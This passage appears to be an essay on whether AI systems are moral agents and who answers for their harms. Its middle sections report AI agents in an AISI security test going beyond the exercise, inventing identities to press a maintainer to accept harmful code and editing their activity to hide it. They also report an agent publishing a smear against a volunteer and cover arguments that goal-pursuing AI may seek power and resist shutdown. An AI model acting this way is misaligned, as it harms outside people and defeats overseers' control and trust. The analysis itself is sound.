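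The paper raises the worry that people who see as much moral agency in a chatbot or a car as in a corporation may blame the developers less. *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) suggests that this needn't follow. It describes a view on which certain AI systems should count as moral agents because treating them that way benefits the people they affect. On this view, blame or praise goes to the people causally accountable for what the system did, whether or not they intended it. The 2025 paper analyses earlier psychological experiments together and finds that ordinary judgements come close to this view. If this is right, people can call an AI system a moral agent and still blame its makers, though they are then using the term in something closer to its wide sense.

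Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested more directly whether perceived agency affects moral judgement. People tend to judge machines by results and humans by their intentions. In a randomised experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much agency and experience (the capacity to feel) a machine seemed to have. People judged the machine more as they would a human when it seemed to have more agency, but not when it seemed to have more experience.

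Zhang and colleagues' finding may be weaker evidence than it appears that people infer moral agency from ordinary agency. They describe a machine's agency as its ability to plan and act, but they checked whether their descriptions had worked by asking about self-restraint, memory and telling right from wrong. Participants may have changed their moral judgements because they thought the machine knew right from wrong, in which case they did not infer moral agency from ordinary agency. Testing this would require describing a machine that plans very well but has no idea what is wrong with theft.

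*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* covers 36 studies and concludes that humanlike behaviour can increase how much moral agency people see in a machine, and that its appearance and presentation may also do so. The observer's age and culture may matter too, as may the setting, such as a military operation. Overall, people seem to grant machines an "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency, much as they do toddlers.

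Wording may have a similar influence. *Robots as Moral Agents* (O'Reilly, 2025) uses short written stories to test whether people hold a robot more responsible when its action turns out badly, and whether describing the action in mental terms makes a difference. "The robot decided to ignore the alarm" and "the robot did not respond to the alarm" can report the same event, but the first attributes a decision to the robot that people could blame it for.

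A friendlier style can also increase a chatbot's social presence, the sense of dealing with somebody, but this doesn't show whether people would blame it for mistakes. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated, with small changes, an earlier experiment on chatbots that write to customers in a conversational, human way. This style again increased social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than before. The experiment measured social presence and attitudes to the brand, so a company can't conclude that customers would forgive a friendly chatbot for losing their order, or that they would blame it instead of the company.

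### From the observer to the system

In experiments on moral agency, people's ratings of a machine vary with things that can't affect what it is able to do, such as the rater's age or whether the machine appears in a military story. Some of the ratings may still be right, but a high rating alone can't show that a machine is a moral agent.

The more often people sense an agent when there is none, the weaker the evidence their impression provides. Suppose an observer senses an agent in 95 per cent of cases where there is one and in 60 per cent of cases where there isn't. These figures are invented, but if Barrett is right, the second should be high. If the observer started out thinking the chances were even, the impression should raise her estimate only to 95 ÷ (95 + 60), or about 61 per cent. Behaviour that is rarer among non-agents, such as finding a new way to a goal when somebody blocks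 the old one, would be better evidence.

Some researchers would reject the distinction between seeming to be an agent and being one. Pelikan and colleagues hold that an object has agency only if the participants in an event demonstrably treat it as an agent. This is a sensible rule for studying how a family interacts with a robot, because it keeps the researcher from imposing her own theory on what they do. But as an account of what the robot Cozmo is, it implies that Cozmo gained and lost agency several times in a minute as the family's treatment of it changed. Pelikan and colleagues accept this and call agency a transient phenomenon. Whether a machine will keep pursuing a goal after everyone has left the room is a different question.

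Takayama's position is more modest. She sets aside what a robot really is and studies how people perceive it, because people act on their perceptions. Studying perceptions is enough for a designer who wants to know whether visitors will make way for a robot, but not for a court that has to decide whether the robot could have done otherwise.

Most of these experiments don't supply the evidence that even a behaviourist would need, someone who holds that behaviour is all anyone can go by, with machines as with colleagues. They record how people behave when they meet a machine, but a behaviourist about machines needs to know how the machine behaves, in many more situations than a short film or a minute of play can cover. Heider and Simmel's viewers couldn't interfere with the film. If one of them had been able to hold the door shut, the large triangle would have carried on along its path, because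 it was only a picture of a piece of cardboard. Cozmo has no speech recognition, so nothing Niklas said in reply to its greeting could have changed what it did next.

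## Working through incidents: what kind of agent acted, and who answers for it

Cozmo's greeting did nobody any harm, so the family could leave open what kind of thing had spoken to Niklas. Other AI systems have misinformed a bereaved customer, put pressure on a programmer to accept harmful code, and attacked a man's character in public. Anyone who investigates an incident like these should ask the following questions in order:

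1. Which system acted, and at what level of abstraction is the investigator describing it?
2. Is that system an agent?
3. Is it a social agent?
4. Is it a moral agent in the strict sense?
5. Which people or companies had control over what it did, knowledge of what it might do, or a duty to prevent the harm?

Even if we found a moral agent, we would still need to ask who else should answer for the incident. If a shop assistant cheats a customer, the shop may have to answer for it too.

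Control, knowledge and duty can belong to different people. Suppose a robot mower destroys a neighbour's tulips. The manufacturer knew that the mower sometimes misjudges the edge of a lawn, the owner's son was holding the remote control, and the owner had promised the neighbour to keep the mower off her flowers. Each has something to answer for, whether or not the mower is an agent.

### Air Canada's chatbot

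Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, a discount for people who travel because a close relative has died. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page with the correct policy, which ruled out claims after the journey. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the discount, but the airline refused it.

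In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. This covered the $650.88 difference between the $1,630.36 Moffatt paid for flights and the $979.48 they would have cost with the discount, plus interest and fees.

The case is best known for the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which is how the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, worded the airline's argument. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but gave no reason. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission".

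The word "agent" may have added to the confusion. In law, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal, who is normally liable for what the agent tells customers in the course of the job. If the chatbot had been Air Canada's agent in this sense, the airline's defence would have been weaker.

The airline didn't explain what kind of system the chatbot was, and Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, notes that apparently nobody gave evidence about who had designed or programmed it. We can therefore describe the chatbot only at the user's level of abstraction, where it answered a question and invited a customer to send in a form. That makes it a social actor in Jackson and Williams's terms, and perhaps a social agent. Nobody suggested that the chatbot understood why misleading a grieving person is wrong.

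Rivers did not need to know any of this to decide the case. He treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which means failing to take reasonable care to give people accurate information. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that the information was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless, that it was reasonable to rely on the information, and that relying on it had cost money. These conditions concern the airline and its customer, so none of them requires a finding about the chatbot's agency. Rivers held that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page.

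Air Canada also had control, since one of its representatives admitted in an email that the chatbot had used misleading words and that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline's best argument was that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. A customer may also have more reason to rely on a chatbot than on a general page, because the chatbot seems to answer her particular question.

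The decision has limited authority because the tribunal's decisions don't bind courts and the airline argued its case poorly, referring to the terms of its contract without producing them. With better preparation, it might have won based on what its customers had agreed to, but the chatbot's agency would still have been irrelevant.

### The responsibility gap

Air Canada could have discovered the mistake by asking its own chatbot about bereavement fares. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the harder case of machines whose mistakes nobody can discover in advance. His argument for what he called a "responsibility gap" runs roughly as follows:

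1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. Nobody can sufficiently predict or control a machine that goes on learning while people use it.
3. Its makers and users are therefore not responsible for what it does as a result of that learning.
4. The machine isn't responsible either, so nobody is.

Matthias thought that society would have to stop using such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them.

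Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose the wrong target. The officer who sent it out didn't choose this target. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that fighting a war justly requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths, and concluded that it would be wrong to use weapons like this. On his view, the responsibility gap doesn't excuse an army that uses them anyway.

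The weak point in both arguments is what counts as being able to predict something. A man who keeps a tiger in his garden can't predict whom it will attack, or when, but he knows that tigers attack people. If it mauls the postman, the owner is responsible because he took the risk. Someone who releases a learning machine knowing that she can't foresee its behaviour has also taken a risk, and she can't use her ignorance as an excuse.

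Matthias could reply that some risks are worth taking. Suppose a program that controls insulin pumps has saved thousands of lives and was thoroughly tested, but then learns something odd and gives a patient a fatal overdose. Nobody was careless, so nobody seems to deserve blame. But the same is true when a well-tested drug kills someone through a side effect nobody could have known about. People call that a tragedy and don't usually look for a culprit. The insulin case feels different mainly to someone who thinks of the overdose as an act, because an act seems to need a person to blame. If the program is an agent but not a moral agent, there may be no such person, and the death is closer to the drug death.

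Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argued that responsibility takes several forms, using a distinction made by the philosopher David Shoemaker. An act may reflect someone's character, someone may be able to give the reasons for it, or someone may be a fitting target for anger and sanctions. If one form doesn't apply, another may. The makers of the insulin program don't deserve anger, but they can explain why they released it, compensate the family and correct the fault.

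Defenders of the responsibility gap can accept all of this, since they were mainly worried about blame. The two sides disagree partly about how much blame matters. The answers Tigard points to may be enough for a family that wants to know what happened and to stop it happening again. Sparrow would say they aren't enough for deliberate killing in war. Tigard's view also works only if an identifiable person or organisation chose to use the machine and is willing, or can be made, to answer for it.

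### A security test with invented identities

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new AI models can do, including whether criminals could use them to attack computers. In July 2026, it set AI agents a security challenge inside a simulated network and gave them access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts, or "runs", by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

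Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 took its actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This rate is a poor guide to how often such actions happen elsewhere, because most of them were part of one agent's sustained effort and AISI had removed some of the usual safeguards.

In that effort, the agent tried to get harmful code into a real piece of public software. It looked up the software's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

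#### Which system, and what kind of agent

The system that acted was Mythos 5 without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI had deliberately switched them off, so this wasn't a version that customers could buy. But nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so the missing filters alone can't explain why it did.

The boundary between one agent and the next is also unclear. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. An investigator who read the record of only one later run would see an agent with an account it hadn't created, and would need the other records to see that several agents were building on each other's work, although AISI had set them up to work independently.

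These agents all score high on goal-directedness and planning in Dung's sense, because when one route failed they looked for another. Enactivists would still deny that they were agents, since they had no existence of their own to maintain. Inventing identities is social action in Castelfranchi's strong sense if the agent's states count as beliefs and goals, because invented identities are useful only for what they lead somebody to believe. It would also pass Jackson and Williams's test at the maintainer's level of abstraction, because several people who all want the same approval impose on him more than one does.

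It is harder to say whether it was a moral agent. Covering its tracks suggests that it had some representation of what people would object to. A burglar who wears gloves has that too, and we take the gloves as a sign that he knows burglary is wrong, since we already know that he is a person who understands moral reasons. The agent could have covered its tracks because it had learned that people block accounts that look suspicious.

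AISI also can't yet say when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. An actor who lies to another character on stage isn't being dishonest. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, it would have an excuse even if it were a moral agent, like the man in Strawson's example who was pushed. If it isn't a moral agent, it doesn't need an excuse, and its position is closer to the child's. The evidence so far doesn't show which description is right.

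#### Who had control, knowledge and duty

The people at AISI had a good deal of control. They chose to allow internet access and disable the filters, and they relied on general security monitoring, which alerted them only after the agent had acted. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They had also misconfigured the task in a number of runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could succeed only by going outside the rules. The misconfiguration explains only part of what happened, because in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went outside them.

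Nobody at AISI predicted the fake identities, which on Matthias's argument would count against holding anyone there responsible. But AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement soon enough as the models improved. Its staff could have known that a more capable agent might use the internet in unwelcome ways without foreseeing this particular trick. They also owed some care to people outside the laboratory, who hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment.

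Anthropic's share of the responsibility is less clear. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving real people, partly because this had seemed unnecessary for models that developers had trained to behave well, so it was relying to that extent on the developers' work. How much Anthropic should answer for depends on what it knew about the model's behaviour without filters and what it told AISI.

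The aftermath fits Tigard's view. AISI published an account of its mistakes, informed the people the agents had contacted, and promised tighter controls and live monitoring. It could do this without first deciding whether the agent was a moral agent.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he turned down a code contribution from an account that called itself MJ Rathbun and appeared to be an AI agent. Willison (2026) reported that the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The project requires a human to take part in new contributions, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners to learn from.

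The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that connects a language model to tools and to a "soul document", a file that describes the agent's personality and that the agent can edit. A few days after the attack, someone anonymously claimed to be its operator. Shambaugh reproduces that person's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, but nobody has been able to verify it. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) still lists the agent as having "allegedly" published the post.

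Shambaugh has estimated the odds of three explanations. The last two columns of the table, which are not his, address the questions about agency and responsibility for each explanation.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Who composed the attack | What the operator has to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent acted without direction | 75% | The AI agent | Careless set-up and supervision |
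| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The AI agent, on a person's behalf | The attack itself |
| A person pretended to be an AI agent | 5% | A human being | The attack itself |

Shambaugh supports the first explanation by citing a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, long posts that appeared too close together for a person to have written them, and the agent's later apology, which doesn't fit a human prankster well. Against it, he notes that the operator could have invented the whole statement and messaged the agent throughout. The odds are his own judgement about an attack on himself, but he gives the evidence on each side.

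The agent's soul document was combative and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. Even if the agent acted without direction, the operator may have written the document that way, or the agent may have made it combative by rewriting it bit by bit. The operator claims not to know when some of the lines appeared.

#### Effective social action without a settled culprit

If the agent did write the post, it was acting socially by almost any test. The post damaged Shambaugh's public image and put pressure on him to accept the code. It also persuaded some readers. Shambaugh informally estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where readers had followed a link to its blog and hadn't seen his account of what happened.

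None of this shows that the agent could recognise the post as unfair. Its apology is the best evidence that it could, but that evidence is weak because the agent left the post online after apologising. A person who meant the apology would normally have taken the post down or explained why they hadn't.

The operator is a better candidate for responsibility under every explanation. By their own account, they usually answered the agent's reports with instructions such as "you respond, dont ask me", and they didn't read the post before the agent published it. When the agent reported the criticism it was getting, they told it to act more professionally. They kept it running for six days after the attack and haven't explained why.

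If the operator is telling the truth, they neither intended the attack nor foresaw it. But they could have asked to see each post before publication and chose not to, so not having seen the attack beforehand is no defense.

Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference to the public whether operators direct such attacks or agents drift into them, because harassment has become easy either way. That is a good argument for precautions, but when people assign blame, they rightly distinguish a driver who shuts her eyes from one who aims at a cyclist.

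Somebody should answer for this attack, so the case doesn't contain a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. The problem is that nobody knows who that person is. The operator ran the agent on models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it was doing. This is close to what Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink, although they were writing about government offices. They stress that digital systems don't automatically keep the records needed for accountability, so somebody has to decide to keep them. A website that linked each AI agent's account to a known person would have made the operator traceable without reducing the agent's autonomy.

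In a smaller incident in the same affair, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. He pointed this out, and the site withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations. Again, an AI system had produced false statements about him that no one seems to have intended, but this time he knew whom to complain to, and the publisher answered within days.

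### Treating AI systems somewhat as companies are treated

Some philosophers would include the AI system itself among those who can answer for a harm. They compare it to a company, which courts can fine even if, as critics like Velasquez argue, it has no mind of its own.

Christian List developed the comparison in a 2021 paper on group agency and artificial intelligence. He argued that companies and AI systems raise similar problems because both are non-human agents that can do a lot of good or harm. He tentatively defended the view that an AI system could be a responsible moral agent under suitable conditions, and that it could have limited rights and legal personhood. He also proposed that regulators allow an autonomous system in dangerous settings only if its makers have built it to function as a moral agent, or if somebody has accepted liability for what it does.

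The second half of that rule is more useful at present. The insulin program doesn't understand moral reasons, but a regulator following List could still approve it if the manufacturer accepted liability for overdoses. The patient would be protected, and nobody would have to find out whether the program was a moral agent. The rule would also have applied to Rathbun's operator if publishing articles about named people counted as dangerous, which is debatable.

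Chai and Railton compare AI agents to companies. A company can outlive all its members, own things that none of them own, and stay politically neutral when they all have strong opinions. Courts and regulators can fine it, withdraw its licence, declare it bankrupt or break it up. None of this requires the company to have a unified mind or moral emotions. They think it is enough that a company can pursue goals, cooperate, follow or break norms, and gain or lose by what happens to it. They conclude that the law could regulate AI agents and hold them to account in much the same sense.

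The comparison is weakest on the last condition, that the agent can gain or lose. A fine affects what a company does because shareholders lose money and managers may lose their jobs, so both groups have reason to prevent the next offence. An AI agent has no shareholders of its own. Chai and Railton reply in effect that any agent needs freedom, security and resources to pursue its goals, so it has something to lose. That could be true of a system that runs for years and manages its own budget. It isn't true of AISI's agents, because their work ended with their runs, and a penalty in September could not have affected an agent that stopped in July.

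Treating an AI system as a separate legal person could also leave the people it harms without full compensation. Suppose a trading firm gives such a system its riskiest business and an account with $50,000 in it, and the system then causes losses of $1 million. If the victims can claim only from the system, they get five cents for every dollar they lost, and the firm keeps whatever it had earned before. Companies already create this problem with subsidiaries, so the objection doesn't apply only to AI personhood. List's condition about liability would solve it here. If the firm had to insure the system for $1 million, the victims would recover everything, but the insurance would be the reason, and the system's legal personhood would have contributed nothing.

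### Fourie's typology

People resist giving AI systems any legal standing partly because it sounds like calling them moral agents. Fourie tries to separate legal from moral agency by classifying agency along three dimensions: its *nature* (moral or legal), its *mode* (individual or collective), and its *locus* (human or non-human). He sorts the eight resulting combinations by how widely people accept them. The examples follow his discussion.

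| Nature | Mode | Locus | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Individual | Human | An adult who keeps or breaks a promise | Conventional |
| Legal | Individual | Human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Legal | Collective | Non-human | A company that sues a supplier | Conventional |
| Moral | Collective | Human | A nation that people hold responsible for an atrocity | Contested |
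| Legal | Collective | Human | A nation that owes reparations | Contested |
| Moral | Collective | Non-human | A company that people blame for a wrong | Contested |
| Legal | Individual | Non-human | An AI system that bears legal duties | Controversial |
| Moral | Individual | Non-human | An AI system that acts on moral reasons | Controversial |

Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the demanding standard for moral agency. He treats legal agency separately, since companies have it whether or not they are moral agents. He suggests considering legal agency for AI systems whose behaviour is persistent, autonomous, hard to detect and impossible to trace to a particular human decision. Developers and owners would still be responsible as well. He accepts that lawmakers would then have to work out what duties such a system had and what should happen when it broke them.

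His opening example, AISI's test, doesn't support the proposal very well, because AISI found the behaviour, traced it to its own decisions and took steps to correct them. The agents also reused each other's accounts, which makes it doubtful that "individual" is the right mode for them. A court would have to decide whether to summon one run, all of them, or the model.

After the attack, Shambaugh had nobody to sue, but treating the agent as a legal person would not have helped him by itself. He could have sued the agent, but it presumably had no money, and its operator could have deleted it. Legal personhood would have helped him only if the law had also required operators to register their agents and put up funds for damages. Registration would have revealed the operator, whom he could then have sued directly.

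Fourie's distinction still helps people who reject his proposal. It shows that "AI systems should never be legal persons, because they can't understand right and wrong" is a bad argument, since newborns are legal persons and don't understand right and wrong either. "AI systems should be legal persons, because they now act autonomously" is also a bad argument, because lawmakers grant legal standing because it is useful, and they have to show that it would be useful for AI systems.

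### The law as it stands

As of October 2026, lawmakers have mostly chosen to keep people and companies answerable by removing an excuse, extending the rules on defective products to software, and refusing AI systems legal personhood.

#### California's Assembly Bill 316

California addressed the argument that Rivers had attributed to Air Canada in Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. Since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that a plaintiff blames for a harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who introduced the bill, described it as a simple guardrail that would hold up as the technology changes.

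The code's definition covers systems with varying levels of autonomy, so the rule doesn't imply that AI systems lack it. Even if a defendant is right that the system acted on its own, that doesn't help the defendant. The law should work this way if agency and responsibility are separate matters.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow. It doesn't make anybody automatically liable, so a plaintiff still has to prove her case. Defendants may present evidence about what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable. According to a machine-written summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, they may also argue that other people were partly at fault.

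These exceptions reopen part of the responsibility gap. A company that can't argue that the AI acted by itself can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do, which is close to Matthias's argument. Courts will have to distinguish these two defences. The tiger example suggests that a company should have to show that it couldn't have foreseen this kind of harm, not just its exact form, which hardly anybody can foresee.

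#### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

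Some of its rules bear directly on machines that learn. Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after release if it still controlled the product at that point, for instance through updates. A court may presume a defect if the injured person shows that there probably was one and the case is so technical that she would have great difficulty proving it.

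For the patient whose insulin program learns something dangerous, this closes much of the gap in practice. Her claim depends on whether the product was safe, so she can win even if no programmer deserves blame. But manufacturers can generally still avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. So a harm that no one could have foreseen may still go uncompensated.

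The directive would have done little in the three incidents. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Moffatt lost only money. Shambaugh suffered an attack on his reputation, which would qualify only if it had caused medically recognised harm to his mental health. AISI found no harm.

#### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law also denies it to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. A 2024 Utah law forbids public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for an AI system. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, proposed going further by declaring AI systems "nonsentient", barring them from owning property, running companies or marrying, and making their owners or users answerable for the harm they cause.

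A state can decide who may own property in it, so these laws settle whether an AI system is a legal person there. They rule out Fourie's proposal in those states and prevent the trading firm from shifting responsibility to its system. But the Ohio bill's declaration about sentience can't settle whether a system feels anything, because that is a question of fact. The bill doesn't need the declaration either, since the law treats companies as persons even though they aren't sentient.

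## Checking arguments about danger, alignment and moral status

Ohio's bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient". A nonsentient machine isn't necessarily safe, though some people would find the declaration reassuring because a machine that feels nothing can't hate anyone. Pursuing goals also doesn't show that a machine deserves moral consideration. Inferring safety from a lack of feeling, or moral status from goals, requires a step from one kind of agency to another. So do the common claims that a system with good moral answers is a moral agent and that only a moral agent could be a safe AI.

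### "It has no intentions or conscience, so it can't be dangerous"

This argument starts from the reasonable point that we fear a stranger with a knife because of what he may intend, but we don't fear a knife in a drawer. If a program has no real intentions and no conscience, it seems to be a tool like the knife, with its user responsible for any harm it does.

The mistake is to treat having intentions and pursuing goals as the same thing. A system may have no reasons that it could recognise as its own and still keep working towards a result, finding another route when somebody blocks the first. The lack of a conscience isn't reassuring either, because conscience is one of the things that stop people from doing harm.

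Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, kept these matters apart before AI agents were common. They state that their paper is not about the moral agency or consciousness of machines. They list four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination: goal-directedness, long-term planning, *directness of impact* and *underspecification*, which means that a system can reach a goal without anyone telling it how. Dung's dimensions include all of these except underspecification, though he calls directness of impact efficacy.

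Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes the summary, so she can reject a bad source at any stage. A more agentic system needs only the subject and does the rest. This saves her a lot of work, but she no longer decides which papers are relevant. The system can do all this without knowing or caring whether the review is fair.

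Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" partly to oppose the view that developers fully control what their systems do. Their point covers more than bugs. A program that predicts what people will click on can improve its score by learning their tastes, or by changing those tastes until they are easier to predict. Its training may reward the second method even though nobody asked for it.

Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that systems able to make decisions over long periods in open-ended settings were not yet widely available to the public. Companies now sell such systems, and the systems can complete much longer tasks than before. This supports the warning Chan and colleagues gave about the direction of development, but they did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was.

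Dung asks which of his five dimensions of agency would matter if an AI system tried to gain power at humanity's expense. Goal-directedness seems necessary, because behaviour without goals wouldn't systematically aim at power. When autonomy and efficacy are low, people who notice a problem can stop prompting the system or stop carrying out its suggestions. Long schemes also require planning. Intentionality, or acting for reasons, is the only dimension whose effect he finds unclear, although the argument treats real intentions as essential to danger. A system that reflects on its goals might be harder to predict, or it might be less inclined to seek power.

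#### How a harmless goal leads to harm

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. It describes two ways agency can go wrong without malice. In *goal misspecification*, people state a goal ambiguously, and the system pursues an interpretation they didn't intend. In *goal misgeneralisation*, people state the right goal, but the system learns a different one that produced the same behaviour during training.

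Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent to shorten its waiting list, and the agent deletes everyone who hasn't answered a letter within a week. The hospital has misspecified the goal. Now suppose the hospital had asked the agent to get more patients treated. During training, the list got shorter only when patients were treated, so the agent learned to shorten the list instead. Nobody can see the difference between the two goals until the agent gets access to the records and starts deleting names.

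Bengio and colleagues also argue that almost any goal can lead an agent to protect itself and acquire power, because an agent that is switched off can't achieve much. The agent doesn't have to fear death to act this way, as long as it treats being switched off as an obstacle to its plan. They accept that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, but argue for caution because it could be extremely severe.

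#### An AI without goals of its own

If danger comes from the pursuit of goals, one remedy is to build capable systems that don't pursue any. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts, one that produces theories to explain what it has observed and one that uses those theories to answer questions. It would give probabilities and would not act to bring about any outcome. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it as a guardrail that checks an AI agent's proposed actions.

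A guardrail of this kind has to take several theories into account. Suppose an AI agent wants to delete some old files from a hospital's server. On one theory, nobody uses the files, and the chance of harm is 0.1 per cent. On the other, a heart monitor still reads them, and the chance of harm is 30 per cent. If the guardrail gives these theories probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, then

P(harm) = (0.9 × 0.001) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.0309

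or about 3 per cent. If the hospital accepts a risk of at most 1 per cent, the guardrail blocks the deletion. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would have allowed it. The figures are invented, but they show why Bengio and colleagues want the system to be uncertain in the right way.

One difficulty is that predictions can change what happens. A forecast that one candidate will win an election may persuade her opponent's supporters to stay at home. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system to predict what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no influence. A guardrail that blocks actions automatically also affects the world without a person in between, so it has some efficacy in Dung's sense. But it is supposed to lack a goal that it would use this power to achieve. Bengio and colleagues offer methods for preventing it from developing one, but their proposal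 is a research plan, and no one has yet shown that the methods work in a very capable system.

A system without goals could still help people do harm, since an accurate account of how a disease spreads is useful to terrorists as well as doctors. Chai and Railton think the greatest threat for now may come from the ways people design, train and misuse AI agents.

Replacing "intentions or conscience" with "the ability to pursue goals without people's help" repairs the argument, because a system without this ability can't carry out a long harmful plan by itself. The repaired argument holds for a plain chatbot, though people may still misuse the chatbot or believe its mistakes. It doesn't cover an AI agent with a browser, a bank card and a week to work, since that agent can pursue goals without people's help.

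### "It gives good moral answers, so it is a moral agent"

We usually find out whether someone understands a moral problem by talking to her about it. If her answers are sensible and she can explain them, we tend to trust her judgement, and it may seem unfair to hold a language model to a different standard.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* traces a similar idea to Descartes. He thought that the only reliable outward sign of thought was the ability to use words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances, and that no machine could do this. Alan Turing later suggested a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. But he didn't claim that passing the test would logically prove that a machine was thinking. This caution matters more now that language models give fitting answers on almost any subject,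 because people still disagree about whether the models understand anything.

#### A moral version of Turing's test

*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) adapts Turing's test to moral questions. Judges first compared the quality of answers without knowing that a computer had written some of them. They then had to tell the computer's answers from the human ones.

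The order matters because judges who knew about the computer from the start might have rated its answers lower or higher. The experimenters also left the language model on its default settings and didn't tell it to pose as a human, so the judges saw roughly what an ordinary user would see. The judges didn't converse with the model. Many people use a chatbot in a similar way, asking one question and leaving, but no judge could point out a contradiction or ask the model to defend its answer.

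The two parts measure different things, so a model could do very well in the first because judges admire its answers, and fail the second because those answers are too polished to pass as human. That failure wouldn't be evidence of poor moral reasoning. Success in both parts would show what judges think of the answers, but not how the model arrived at them, since an advice columnist who copied all her replies from a wiser colleague would also do well.

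#### Reasoning or reproduction

The worry about copying is serious because language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including moral philosophy, advice columns and family arguments. When a model generates the answer that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway tram, it may have weighed the considerations, or it may be repeating what thousands of people have written about that example.

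Learning from others isn't a fault in itself, since most people first heard from somebody else that stealing is wrong. They show that they have understood it when they apply it to cases nobody mentioned. A test can look for this by changing the wording and the morally relevant facts separately. Suppose Priya is looking after a key for a friend, and he asks for it back:

| | He is fit to drive | He is not fit to drive |
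|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | He is sober and wants his car key: she should return it | He is drunk and wants his car key: she should keep it |
| Unfamiliar wording | He has just had lunch and wants the key to his forklift truck: she should return it | He has just taken a strong sedative and wants the key to his forklift truck: she should keep it |

Suppose two models answer hundreds of questions like these, and both are right 95 per cent of the time when the wording is familiar. When the wording is unfamiliar, the first is still right 93 per cent of the time, but the second is right only 55 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. The second model has probably learned what people say about drunk friends and car keys, while the first seems to have learned what makes it wrong to hand over the key. A critic could object that the training text also mentions forklifts and sedatives.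 Using newly written cases reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Researchers have had a similar dispute about whether language models can work out what other people believe. Chai and Railton report that some studies find this ability in large models, while others attribute the results to superficial patterns and call for tests in which the model interacts with other agents. Moral tests also need to go beyond written questions, because an AI agent might correctly answer that it is wrong to deceive a volunteer with invented identities and then invent some during a task. People also act against the moral views they state, but we can hold them to what they said.

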